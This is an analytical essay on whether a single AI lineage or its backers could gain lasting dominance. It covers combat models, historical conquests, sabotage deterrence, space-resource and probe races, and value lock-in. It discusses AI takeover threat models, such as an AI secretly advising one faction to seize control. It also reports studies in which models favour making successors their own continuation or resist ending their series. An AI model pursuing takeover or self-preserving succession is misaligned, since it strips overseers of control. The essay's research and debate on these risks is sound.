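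These routes differ in how long they take and what they require. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post by pimpale, suggests asking who could use a route, what materials it needs, how long the user must control the AI, and how others could counter it. A cyberattack needs little besides computers, so a lead of a few weeks might be long enough. A drone army needs factories, and if industrial output takes about a year to double, as the estimates discussed earlier suggest, a leader could expand them by only about 40 per cent during a six-month lead.

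### One step ahead or fifteen?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI progress may be too gradual for a small lead to bring dominance. People who favour racing seem to assume that AI at some capability level N will dominate anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N − 1. Very advanced AI could probably dominate a rival that had only today's AI, but by the time anyone builds it, rivals will have better AI too. A leader might need to be at level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15. Evidence that a superintelligence could defeat the armies of 2026 is therefore not enough to show that it could defeat a rival six months behind.

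A model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War makes the difference clearer. Each side's losses are proportional to the other side's numbers multiplied by their effectiveness. It follows that

fighting strength = effectiveness × numbers²

Suppose each step in AI makes a force 10 per cent more effective, and two sides with equal numbers of weapons fight to the finish. A leader one step ahead wins but loses about 70 per cent of its force. A leader 15 steps ahead is 4.2 times as effective as the follower and loses only about 13 per cent. Even then, the follower could match the leader with slightly more than twice as many weapons.

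A single step could still be decisive if it were very large, as it might be in an intelligence explosion, or if it crossed a threshold. Suppose a nuclear power has ten submarines at sea, and a leader can find each of them 95 per cent of the time. If the chances are independent, the leader finds all ten only about 60 per cent of the time, and one surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. But a single advance, such as a new kind of sensor, might reveal all ten at once and remove the deterrent.

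The leader would also have to build the weapon, test it and strike before the follower made the same discovery or found a defence. It would need to be confident that the weapon would work, even though it couldn't rehearse a disarming strike on a nuclear power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could quickly create a large gap. They reply that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it is a weaker reply to the single-lineage argument, because the AI itself could be the winner.

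### The Spanish conquests

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Kokotajlo had made a similar comparison in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) to argue against the idea that a group can take over the world only if it is more powerful than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Their steel swords, armour and horses gave them a large advantage in open battle. The state of Tlaxcala fought them at first, then joined them against its old enemies, the Aztecs. Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. But despite Cortés's better weapons and few thousand allies, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520 and killed perhaps half of them.

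Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed a large share of its people, including Moctezuma's successor. When Cortés returned in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and at least 50,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up less than 2 per cent of his army. The city fell after a siege of less than three months.

In Peru, disease probably arrived before the Spaniards. An epidemic, perhaps of smallpox, killed the Inca emperor in the 1520s, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men ambushed the winner, Atahualpa, at Cajamarca. They captured him and killed thousands of his mostly unarmed followers, with almost no losses. The ambush is the best evidence for the importance of technology, though surprise mattered too. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered then supplied Pizarro with soldiers and porters. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, they besieged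 Cusco for ten months and destroyed several Spanish relief columns in the mountains. Their leader, Manco Inca, learned to fight on a captured horse. An independent Inca state survived until 1572.

Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. The historian Matthew Restall emphasises disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons, and thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. Technology kept a few hundred men alive long enough to become useful allies. Local people then did most of the fighting, while disease weakened the states that might have expelled the invaders. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war, so their accounts need caution. Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, captured important Indian Ocean ports without help from disease,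 but he didn't conquer the empires behind them.

Kokotajlo doesn't think the role of allies weakens the comparison. He wrote in the discussion below Grace's guide that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI secretly advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. After reading more history, he said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

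I think he is right that a small group can win by exploiting other people's conflicts. But the conquests are weak evidence that a small technological lead is enough. The peoples of Mexico and Peru had no iron weapons or horses, which people in Europe and Asia had used for thousands of years. They were many technological steps behind their invaders and had no warning of the gap.

### The American nuclear monopoly

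The US tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. In his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom considers how the US might have used those four years to form a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to bomb any other country's nuclear programme, or it could have offered to give up its monopoly in return for a strong world government. Some people did call for force, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for a preventive strike on the Soviet Union.

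It is doubtful that force would have worked, because the US had very few atomic bombs. According to figures the US government later released, it had 9 at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 at the end of 1948. It had 170 by the end of 1949, but by then its monopoly was over.

In May 1949 a US military committee led by General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. But it didn't expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. A commenter on Grace's guide pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

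The monopoly didn't settle smaller disputes either. In 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The US supplied the city by air and didn't use the bomb.

American leaders were also unwilling to take the risk. Another commenter explained this with Bostrom's point that human groups tend to be cautious. A government offered a 50/50 gamble between world supremacy and destruction would probably refuse, but an AI that cared about the resources of distant galaxies might accept.

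For most of those four years, then, the US probably lacked both the will and the means to take over. A longer monopoly might have changed that, since the US had more than 2,000 bombs by 1955. An AI developer could have a similar problem if it invented a decisive weapon but needed years to build enough of them.

### What could stop a leader

Rivals with nuclear weapons can deter the leader without matching it if they convince it that some of their weapons would survive an attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect these weapons even from a superintelligence. The leader's missile defence would also have to be almost perfect. If a country fires 400 warheads and the defence stops 99 per cent of them, four get through on average. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 400, the defence could miss only about one warhead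 in 3,800. The main reply is that governments can credibly threaten nuclear war only over something extremely important, so a leader that could win every smaller conflict might expand gradually without ever giving its rivals a reason to use their weapons.

Weaker countries could also join forces. In Lanchester's model, five countries that each had as many weapons as the leader could together match a leader whose weapons were 25 times as effective. But if the leader fought them one at a time, it could beat all five with weapons only slightly more than five times as effective. The leader would therefore try to keep them apart, perhaps by offering one of them a share of the gains. Coalitions can also form on the stronger side, as one did in Mexico.

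A company's own government could cut off its electricity, seize its data centres or arrest its executives. Christiano thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. One reply in the same discussion was that a company wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the most important armies. It might also capture its government before the government acted. If the government seized the company, the lead would pass to the state.

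Rivals might not wait for a leader to become dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they propose using that threat as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Countries would start with covert sabotage. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that they might go as far as physically attacking the computers and power supplies used for training. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the largest data centres are vulnerable because they are too big and hot to put underground easily.

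Critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well take the chance. David Abecassis argues that AI doing its own research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months or years. They also think the threat would help even against a determined country, because that country would have to divert resources from research to protection.

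Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to buy time at best, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also worry that if AI makes those data centres very hard to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. A country that misjudged what its rival was training could then start a nuclear war.

### How belief in a decisive lead changes behaviour

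Governments act on what they believe about a lead, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They quote Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that officials who feared falling behind might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the US or China would readily bomb a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. But they note that the US risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a visible intelligence explosion could make an attack more likely.

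They also argue that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence. The US has loosened some chip export controls, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. But if American leaders keep describing a race, China may decide it has to join one.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice as a game between two countries that can each race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

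Their full model allows for unequal countries and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but a simpler version is enough to show how W matters. Suppose the countries are equally capable, and one that races alone always wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 1 − W/2. A country that races alone can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. If its rival pauses, it therefore does better to pause too when

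C > W/0.3 − 1

The less a country expects to lose by coming second, the easier it is to agree on a pause. If the winner takes everything, a catastrophe has to be more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps half (W = 0.5), the catastrophe has to be only about 0.7 times as bad.

Even then, each country has to trust the other. If one races, the other faces the same 15 per cent risk whatever it does, so it might as well race and have a chance of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' full model, both countries race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as a serious danger.

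Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks a treaty would be unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break it and race ahead. He wants the US and its allies to build a lead large enough that they can slow down for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China wouldn't attack first, and that the US would use its lead to make AI safe. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the US.

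### Control by agreement

A singleton could also form without a winner if countries gave one international body control of the most advanced AI and the power to stop anyone else from building it. Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for such a body to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the US offered to put atomic energy under international control. The US wanted inspections and enforcement in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

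Countries negotiating over AI would also have to decide who gives up what first. Checking compliance could be harder, because inspectors can count bombs and missiles more easily than they can measure what an AI system can do.

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the US would win the AI race, it would offer China and other rivals a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on their own AI. They might prefer this to a war they expected to lose, but they would have to trust a country able to dominate them to keep its promise.

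## Would the leader on Earth also take the resources of space?

A leader that controlled all of Earth would still have only a tiny part of the resources that the single-lineage argument covers. The Sun contains 99.8 per cent of the Solar System's mass, and nobody owns it or any of the roughly 250 billion other stars in the Milky Way.

Davidson's Forethought essay explains why space resources could matter even to a country that already dominated the world economy. A lead in technology should be temporary, because the leader eventually runs out of improvements to make and other countries catch up. But suppose the leader produces 90 per cent of world output at its peak and takes 90 per cent of the Solar System's resources. Once other countries have the same technology, it will still have nine times as much energy and material as all of them combined. *How to make the future better* warns that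 a single company could make a temporary lead permanent in the same way.

In this example, the leader's share stays the same when it expands into space. Davidson leaves open whether claiming resources in space could itself be winner-take-all, so that a country with 60 per cent of world output ended up with more than 90 per cent of the Solar System. Other countries would have good reason to resist if they saw this coming. The leader might win them over with a binding promise to leave their territory alone, or it might expand too quickly for them to respond.

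### The race to collect sunlight

The best-known plan for using most of the Sun's output is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how automated machines could build one by taking Mercury apart. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to throw material into space. Other machines would turn the material into collectors, which would send power back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

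The growth rate follows from a few assumptions. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes usable power, and that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. That is enough to lift about a million tonnes a year. If half of the material becomes collectors weighing about 4 kilograms per square metre, each square kilometre provides enough material for about 130 more every year. But the material takes five years to become working collectors, so in the long run the swarm grows about 2.7-fold a year.

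At that pace the machines would use up Mercury in 31 years, and most of the material would leave in the last four. (With 2.7-fold growth, the last four years account for about 98 per cent of it.)

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, uses this plan to argue that whoever starts first has a large advantage. Little is visible for most of the project, so a rival that waits for visible results may start too late. Stone estimates that the area of collectors could grow 80-fold in the first four years after the feedback begins. A rival that noticed a $500 million project at that point would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

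Even a small part of a swarm would be enormously powerful. Collectors that caught 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output would receive 3.8 × 10²³ watts. That is about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about 20 billion times the power that people now use. (Stone gives a figure of 700 million, which fits neither comparison.)

The growth rate also gives a rough answer to Davidson's question. If two builders follow the Mercury plan one year apart, the first will have about 2.7 times as many collectors as the second. If both keep building until together they catch all the sunlight, the first gets 73 per cent of it. With a five-year head start, it gets more than 99 per cent. If collectors doubled every month, a one-year head start would give the first builder about 4,000 times as many as the second. The first builder therefore gets nearly all the sunlight if its head start is many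 times longer than the doubling time.

Nobody knows what the doubling time would be. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), people often predict Dyson swarms soon after an intelligence explosion, but hardly anyone has calculated how long AI of a given ability would need to build one. It cites only one public example of a similar calculation, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could double in weeks.

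One reader objected to Stone's argument, saying that long head starts are unlikely. Anyone who can build self-replicating factories in space can presumably build them on Earth too. If a year's delay would be decisive, no country with the technology will wait a year before it starts expanding.

Stone replied that a weaker country could go into space while the leader was still building up its economy on Earth. The weaker country might already have mines on asteroids, or be willing to make an investment its rivals thought reckless. In that case one lineage could still end up with nearly everything, but it wouldn't be the early leader. Davidson suspected that space might add little to the danger, because Earth has enough room for growth for a country to gain a decisive advantage without leaving it.

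Stone also thought a builder would have about a 20 per cent chance of disguising the project as ordinary asteroid mining, and not for long. Another reader found even this far-fetched, because most of the technology doesn't exist and developing it quickly would take a bigger programme than Apollo, which would be very hard to hide. This reader also doubted that one builder could stay dominant for ever, because sending power between planets is difficult and radiation damages machines.

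Having the most collectors might not secure the sunlight either. Stone points out that a rival could put its own collectors closer to the Sun and shade the leader's. At half the distance, the rival would need only a quarter of the area to block the same light, although its collectors would have to withstand sunlight four times as intense. A latecomer with much less material could therefore take the leader's sunlight, unless the leader used force to stop it.

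Industry in space may begin as a by-product of the AI race. Several large technology companies have announced plans for data centres in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) identifies energy as the main attraction, because solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground. Elon Musk, whose companies launch rockets, train AI and make solar panels, has claimed that space will be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. If he is right, the companies that lead in AI would have a commercial reason to build up industry in space early.

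### What the law allows

The main law on claiming space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. It bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also guarantees every country free access, bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids military bases on celestial bodies. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a country can't get round the ban by having a company claim territory on its behalf.

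The treaty doesn't say whether someone who mines material in space owns it. A US law of 2015 gives American citizens and companies the right to own and sell the resources they extract, but disclaims sovereignty over the places where they extract them. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws that also allow private ownership of mined material. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and its partners drew up in 2020, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation.

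Not all other countries have accepted this reading. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and put mining under an international system, but fewer than 20 countries have joined it, none of them a leading space power. *Paying for Permission* (Patton, 2026) still treats the question of who may extract and own space resources as unresolved.

Fishing is a poor comparison for dismantling a whole planet. Under the American approach, a company that took Mercury apart could own every load of material without claiming the planet. Its rivals could argue that this was appropriation "by any other means", but no court could compel a great power to stop. The treaty doesn't mention sunlight. Countries keep ownership of the objects they launch, and no rule limits how many collectors they can put around the Sun, though they must show "due regard" for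 other countries' interests.

A member can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. A leader that was already far ahead might not care about the law, so an agreement to divide the resources would be easiest to reach while several countries were still strong enough to enforce it.

### Keeping everyone else on Earth

A leader could try to keep the resources of space for itself by sending its own machines out first, then filling the orbits around Earth with so much debris that nobody could follow. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse, considers whether this is possible.

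Accidental debris probably wouldn't be enough to block launches. Satellites stay in crowded orbits for years, but a rocket leaving Earth passes through them in about eight minutes. At present, debris would destroy only about one launch in two million. Collisions between satellites could set off a chain reaction, called Kessler syndrome, in which the fragments cause more collisions. Even on very pessimistic assumptions about the result, Moorhouse calculates that about 78 per cent of launches would still get through.

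Deliberate debris could be much worse, because the chance of escaping falls exponentially with the average number of hits, C:

chance of no hits = e^(−C)

If a rocket is hit ten times on average, its chance of getting through untouched is about 1 in 22,000. By Moorhouse's formula, averaging ten hits would take about 60,000 tonnes of pellets a millimetre across. (His text gives 6,000 tonnes, apparently because of an error converting kilograms to tonnes.) Launching 60,000 tonnes would cost $60 billion at roughly today's price of $1,000 a kilogram. That mass is about 30 times the total payload that everyone put into orbit in 2024.

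This calculation assumes that the pellets are the ideal size and that any hit destroys the rocket. Moorhouse thinks the real amount would probably be 10 to 1,000 times larger, even if nobody took precautions. Rockets could also carry shields. At these speeds, a thin sheet of metal a little way in front of the hull can shatter a pellet into much smaller pieces. If shielding made 99 out of 100 hits harmless, a rocket that took ten hits on average would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

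Other countries would also have time to react. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, and rivals could rush to launch their own craft before the orbits filled up. Those craft would only need to delay the leader's new industrial base, even if they couldn't found one themselves. Moorhouse adds that a leader strong enough to hold off the rest of the world while it closed the route to space could probably have taken control of Earth directly.

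A leader with a base on the Moon would be harder to attack, and the Moon's weak gravity would make it easier to launch rock. But rock thrown towards Earth doesn't settle into a low orbit by itself. Slowing it down by repeated passes through the upper atmosphere would take three to six months, and Moorhouse expects that nearly all of it would burn up or stay in the wrong orbit. Carrying the rock in steerable vehicles would avoid this, but the leader would need a large fleet.

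Besides using debris, a leader could stop launches by shooting down rockets with anti-missile weapons. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of the research, notes that armed forces have probably already studied how to shoot down missiles while their engines are still burning. As with defence against a nuclear attack, the leader would have to stop almost every rocket, because a single self-replicating probe could be enough to start a rival lineage.

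### The race to the stars

Whoever controlled the Sun's output could spread very widely. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete Dyson swarm would need at most six hours to collect the energy to launch probes to every reachable galaxy, if each probe carried a 30-gram machine able to copy itself. The swarm could launch the probes almost simultaneously, and each would fly directly to its target instead of hopping from star to star.

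However, leaving first doesn't guarantee arriving first. Suppose the leader's probe travels at speed v₁, and a follower's probe leaves τ years later at a higher speed, v₂. When the leader's probe has been travelling for t years, it has covered v₁·t and the follower's has covered v₂·(t − τ). Setting the two equal gives the distance at which the follower overtakes:

distance = τ·v₁·v₂ ÷ (v₂ − v₁)

If speeds are given as fractions of the speed of light, the answer is in light-years. The table shows the effect of a one-year head start. The speeds of 50, 80 and 99 per cent come from Armstrong and Sandberg, who use them for probes that slow down with nuclear fission, fusion and antimatter respectively.

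| Leader's speed (% of light speed) | Follower's speed (% of light speed) | Follower overtakes at |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 25.5 light-years |
| 50 | 80 | 1.3 light-years |
| 80 | 99 | 4.2 light-years |
| 99 | 99.9 | 110 light-years |

The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. In the first row, the follower is only slightly faster, but it still reaches all but a couple of hundred stars before the leader does. A modest improvement in engines can therefore matter far more than a year's head start. The faster follower could also reach distant galaxies that the leader never could, because the expansion of the universe is carrying them away. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 50 per cent of light speed can reach about 116 million galaxies, and those launched at 99 per cent about 4.1 billion.

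Overtaking gets harder near the speed of light, because nothing can go faster. A follower travelling at almost light speed would need 99 light-years to catch a probe that left a year earlier at 99 per cent of light speed. The leader's probes would have to travel at about 99.999 per cent of light speed to keep a one-year head start from being overtaken all the way across the galaxy. But faster probes are more vulnerable to dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assume 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, compared with two at the lower speeds.

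A head start in the race to other stars is decisive only if the followers' probes are no faster or the leader stops them from leaving the Solar System. Stone expects the contest to be decided within the Solar System, because anyone who launched for another star before controlling it would have to use slow rockets or depend on lasers near the Sun to push the probe. A rival building a Dyson swarm could block the lasers, then use its own much greater power to send faster probes. Stone roughly estimates that events on Earth account for about 70 per cent of who controls the long-term future, and events elsewhere in the Solar System for nearly all of the remaining 30 per cent.

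### Can the first to arrive keep what it takes?

If all the probes travel at the same top speed, a follower that leaves a year late arrives a year late everywhere. After only a year, the first settler would have little to defend itself with. Under the Mercury plan's assumptions, for example, it would have no new collectors in operation during the first five years. Stone thinks a fight at this stage would probably favour the attacker.

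A settler that had time to build a Dyson swarm would be much harder to remove. Stone guesses that it could then hold off an attacker from another star with only about a fifth as many resources as the attacker. The defender has energy and materials close by and can rebuild what it loses, while the attacker has to send everything across light-years of space. An attacker 100 light-years away also sees the defences as they were a century ago, and must wait another century after the strike to learn whether it worked. To keep the system, the attacker also has to send enough machines to occupy it.

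One participant in a separate online discussion put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent, also because attacking from far away takes a lot of resources. The main counterargument was that the most efficient structures might be large, fragile and unable to dodge. A defender would then have to choose between safety and making full use of its star. Attackers might also find a way to blow up the star, although that would leave them with less to capture.

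A defender may get little warning too. A projectile travelling at 99 per cent of light speed takes 101 years to cross 100 light-years, so light from its launch arrives only one year before it does. A laser beam gives no warning, because it arrives at the same time as the first sign of it. Stone suggests surrounding a star system with a cloud of debris that would absorb the first part of an attack and reveal the rest, but the defender would have to maintain the cloud constantly.

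If defence were easier than attack, that would help the first to arrive, which supports the early-leader claim. But it would also protect every other lineage that settled somewhere first. If a dozen countries each sent out probes in the same decade, they could end up with separate parts of the galaxy and no way to conquer one another. If attack were easier, arriving first would matter much less. One lineage might still take everything, but it would be the strongest and not necessarily the earliest. Easy defence would let an early leader keep the whole galaxy only if it had already stopped everyone else from leaving the Solar System.

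## Would a winner's successors keep its goals?

Suppose one lineage confined everyone else to the Solar System and settled the galaxy alone. A radio message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so the lineage's distant branches couldn't consult each other about anything urgent. They would behave like a single winner only if they kept the same goals. Even if no rival could undo the lineage's victory, its own successors could do so by adopting different goals, so winning is not enough for the last step of the single-lineage argument.

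The original winner's lineage, centralized control and goals could each outlast it. The lineage lasts if the winner's copies, successors or heirs still hold the resources. Centralized control lasts if a single ruler or institution still makes the important decisions. The winner's goals last if the resources are still used to pursue them.

Shared descent, political rule and goals can each survive without the others. All life still descends from a common ancestor, but as Yudkowsky noted, evolution took over the world, not the first replicator's design. The Roman state went from persecuting Christians to making Christianity its official religion in under eighty years, while still ruled by emperors. A religion can keep its aims for centuries while it spreads among peoples who share no ruler and few recent ancestors.

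### Storing a goal for a million years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

Earlier rulers had no good way to record what they wanted. Writing leaves too much out, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. But an institution could store an AI that understood its founders' values in detail, or perhaps an emulation of a founder's brain. For each difficult case, the institution could start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the case and follow the ruling.

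The stored mind would also have to survive damage to its hardware. Suppose it includes a yes-or-no rule, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting that rule wrong by the end of any century. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about once in 3,400 centuries, compared with about once in 100,000 centuries for five copies. If the institution compares the copies every century and restores the majority version, the rule has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving a million years with three copies and about a 91 per cent chance with five. With eleven, the chance of losing it over that time is less than 1 in 200,000.

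Voting works this well only if the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each century of an event that corrupts every copy at once. Over a million years, the chance of at least one such event is about 63 per cent, however many copies there are. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store the copies far apart, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

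An AI that learns about the world might change its goals even if error correction ensures that its program runs correctly. Copies of the same mind may all react to a persuasive argument in the same way, however far apart they are, and then a vote among them would only confirm the change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting the AIs to a tested state and having less informed copies supervise better informed ones. The institution could also give several copies the same facts in different orders to see whether they reach the same conclusion. As a last resort, it could forbid whole lines of philosophy or stop technological progress.

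They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure about preventing drift, because they can't show that they have found every cause of it. Even so, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

The institution would also have to enforce its goals. With an automated army and bureaucracy, it wouldn't depend on people's cooperation, and at the extreme it could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, that would fall to about 7 per cent of world output. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would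 mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

All of this assumes that the founders can give AI the goals they choose. A dominant institution would have an easier task than today's developers, since human-level AI would be enough and no competitor would force it to hurry. The argument is strongest when the winners are human, because Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether a misaligned AI that took over could build an equally stable order.

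### Could it happen this century?

MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues against the view that, extinction aside, the effects of anything we do now will fade away over the very long run. He agrees that societies have always been changing, but compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot.

He thinks several technologies could end the flux. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Rulers could stop ageing or copy their minds, and he imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A dictator who could design the population might not need to repress it, because people would approve of the regime from the start. Believers could alter their own minds so that no evidence would ever change their beliefs. There would also be fewer upheavals once people had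 invented every major technology, and fewer still if one power had no competitors or if defence became so easy that conquest stopped.

The winner could acquire all of this gradually. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period. Lasting a million years takes 17 periods, so its chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17 per cent. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the chance that it never loses power is about 81 per cent.

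MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He expects the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by only about a third this century. Even a world dictator might give up power or reconsider their values, though MacAskill thinks this is less likely when nobody can argue with them. Defence also had the advantage in the age of castles and in trench warfare, until new weapons ended it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his own argument that this could be the most important century in history.

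The historical evidence on ageing is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks replacing old leaders with new ones was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both can be right, because Sandberg estimated how long rulers keep control, while Caplan was describing what happens to a regime's goals when an heir takes over.

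### Building a more capable successor

An AI that wants to keep its goals has its own alignment problem when it builds a more capable AI, because it needs the successor to want the same things. It can't check this by predicting everything the successor will do, because an AI that could do that would already be about as capable as the successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cites mathematical results on goal preservation, but they hold only under certain conditions and for idealised agents. The survey treats the effect of long sequences of updates on real language models as an open question.

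Small risks add up over many generations. If each new system has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance that the original goals survive 20 generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A developer that compared each system only with the one before it might not notice a gradual change. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving AI, therefore measures drift from the original model.

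Goals are probably most at risk of changing during the race. A leader that is six months ahead can't spend a year testing each successor without losing its lead. Once it has no rivals, it can test for as long as it likes or stop building successors altogether. The goals that last may therefore be those of whichever system was in charge when the race ended. These could be very different from the goals of the system that first got ahead, even though both systems belong to the same lineage.

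### What AI systems pass on today

Researchers have begun to treat an AI's attempts to pass on its goals as a risk to test for. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists warning signs such as a model recommending training decisions that would preserve its own characteristics, or opposing safety changes that would alter its behaviour.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its family of models or its goal, without expressing any preferences. They then asked these versions and the original models what they would do if they had a say over a more capable successor. The original models chose to have the successor follow the human operator in 96 per cent of their answers. Models that had learned to identify with their family, goal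 or preferences chose to make the successor their own continuation 43 to 48 per cent of the time.

Another of their tests distinguished concern for lineage from concern for goals. Models trained to identify with their model family were more likely than the original models to object to ending the whole series, but less likely to object to someone replacing their objective. An AI that cared mainly about its lineage might therefore accept a change to its goals. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and none of the models could act on its choice.

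Traits can also pass between models when nobody intends it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a small model to prefer owls and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers alone, had that copy produce more numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls, while the owl-trained model always did. Its immediate successors mentioned them 56 per cent of the time, and the tenth generation did so 21 per cent of the time.

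Vo and colleagues then removed the standing instructions used during the models' training. The tenth generation no longer mentioned owls at all, but its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as that of the owl-loving models. Testing only a model's answers could therefore miss an inherited trait.

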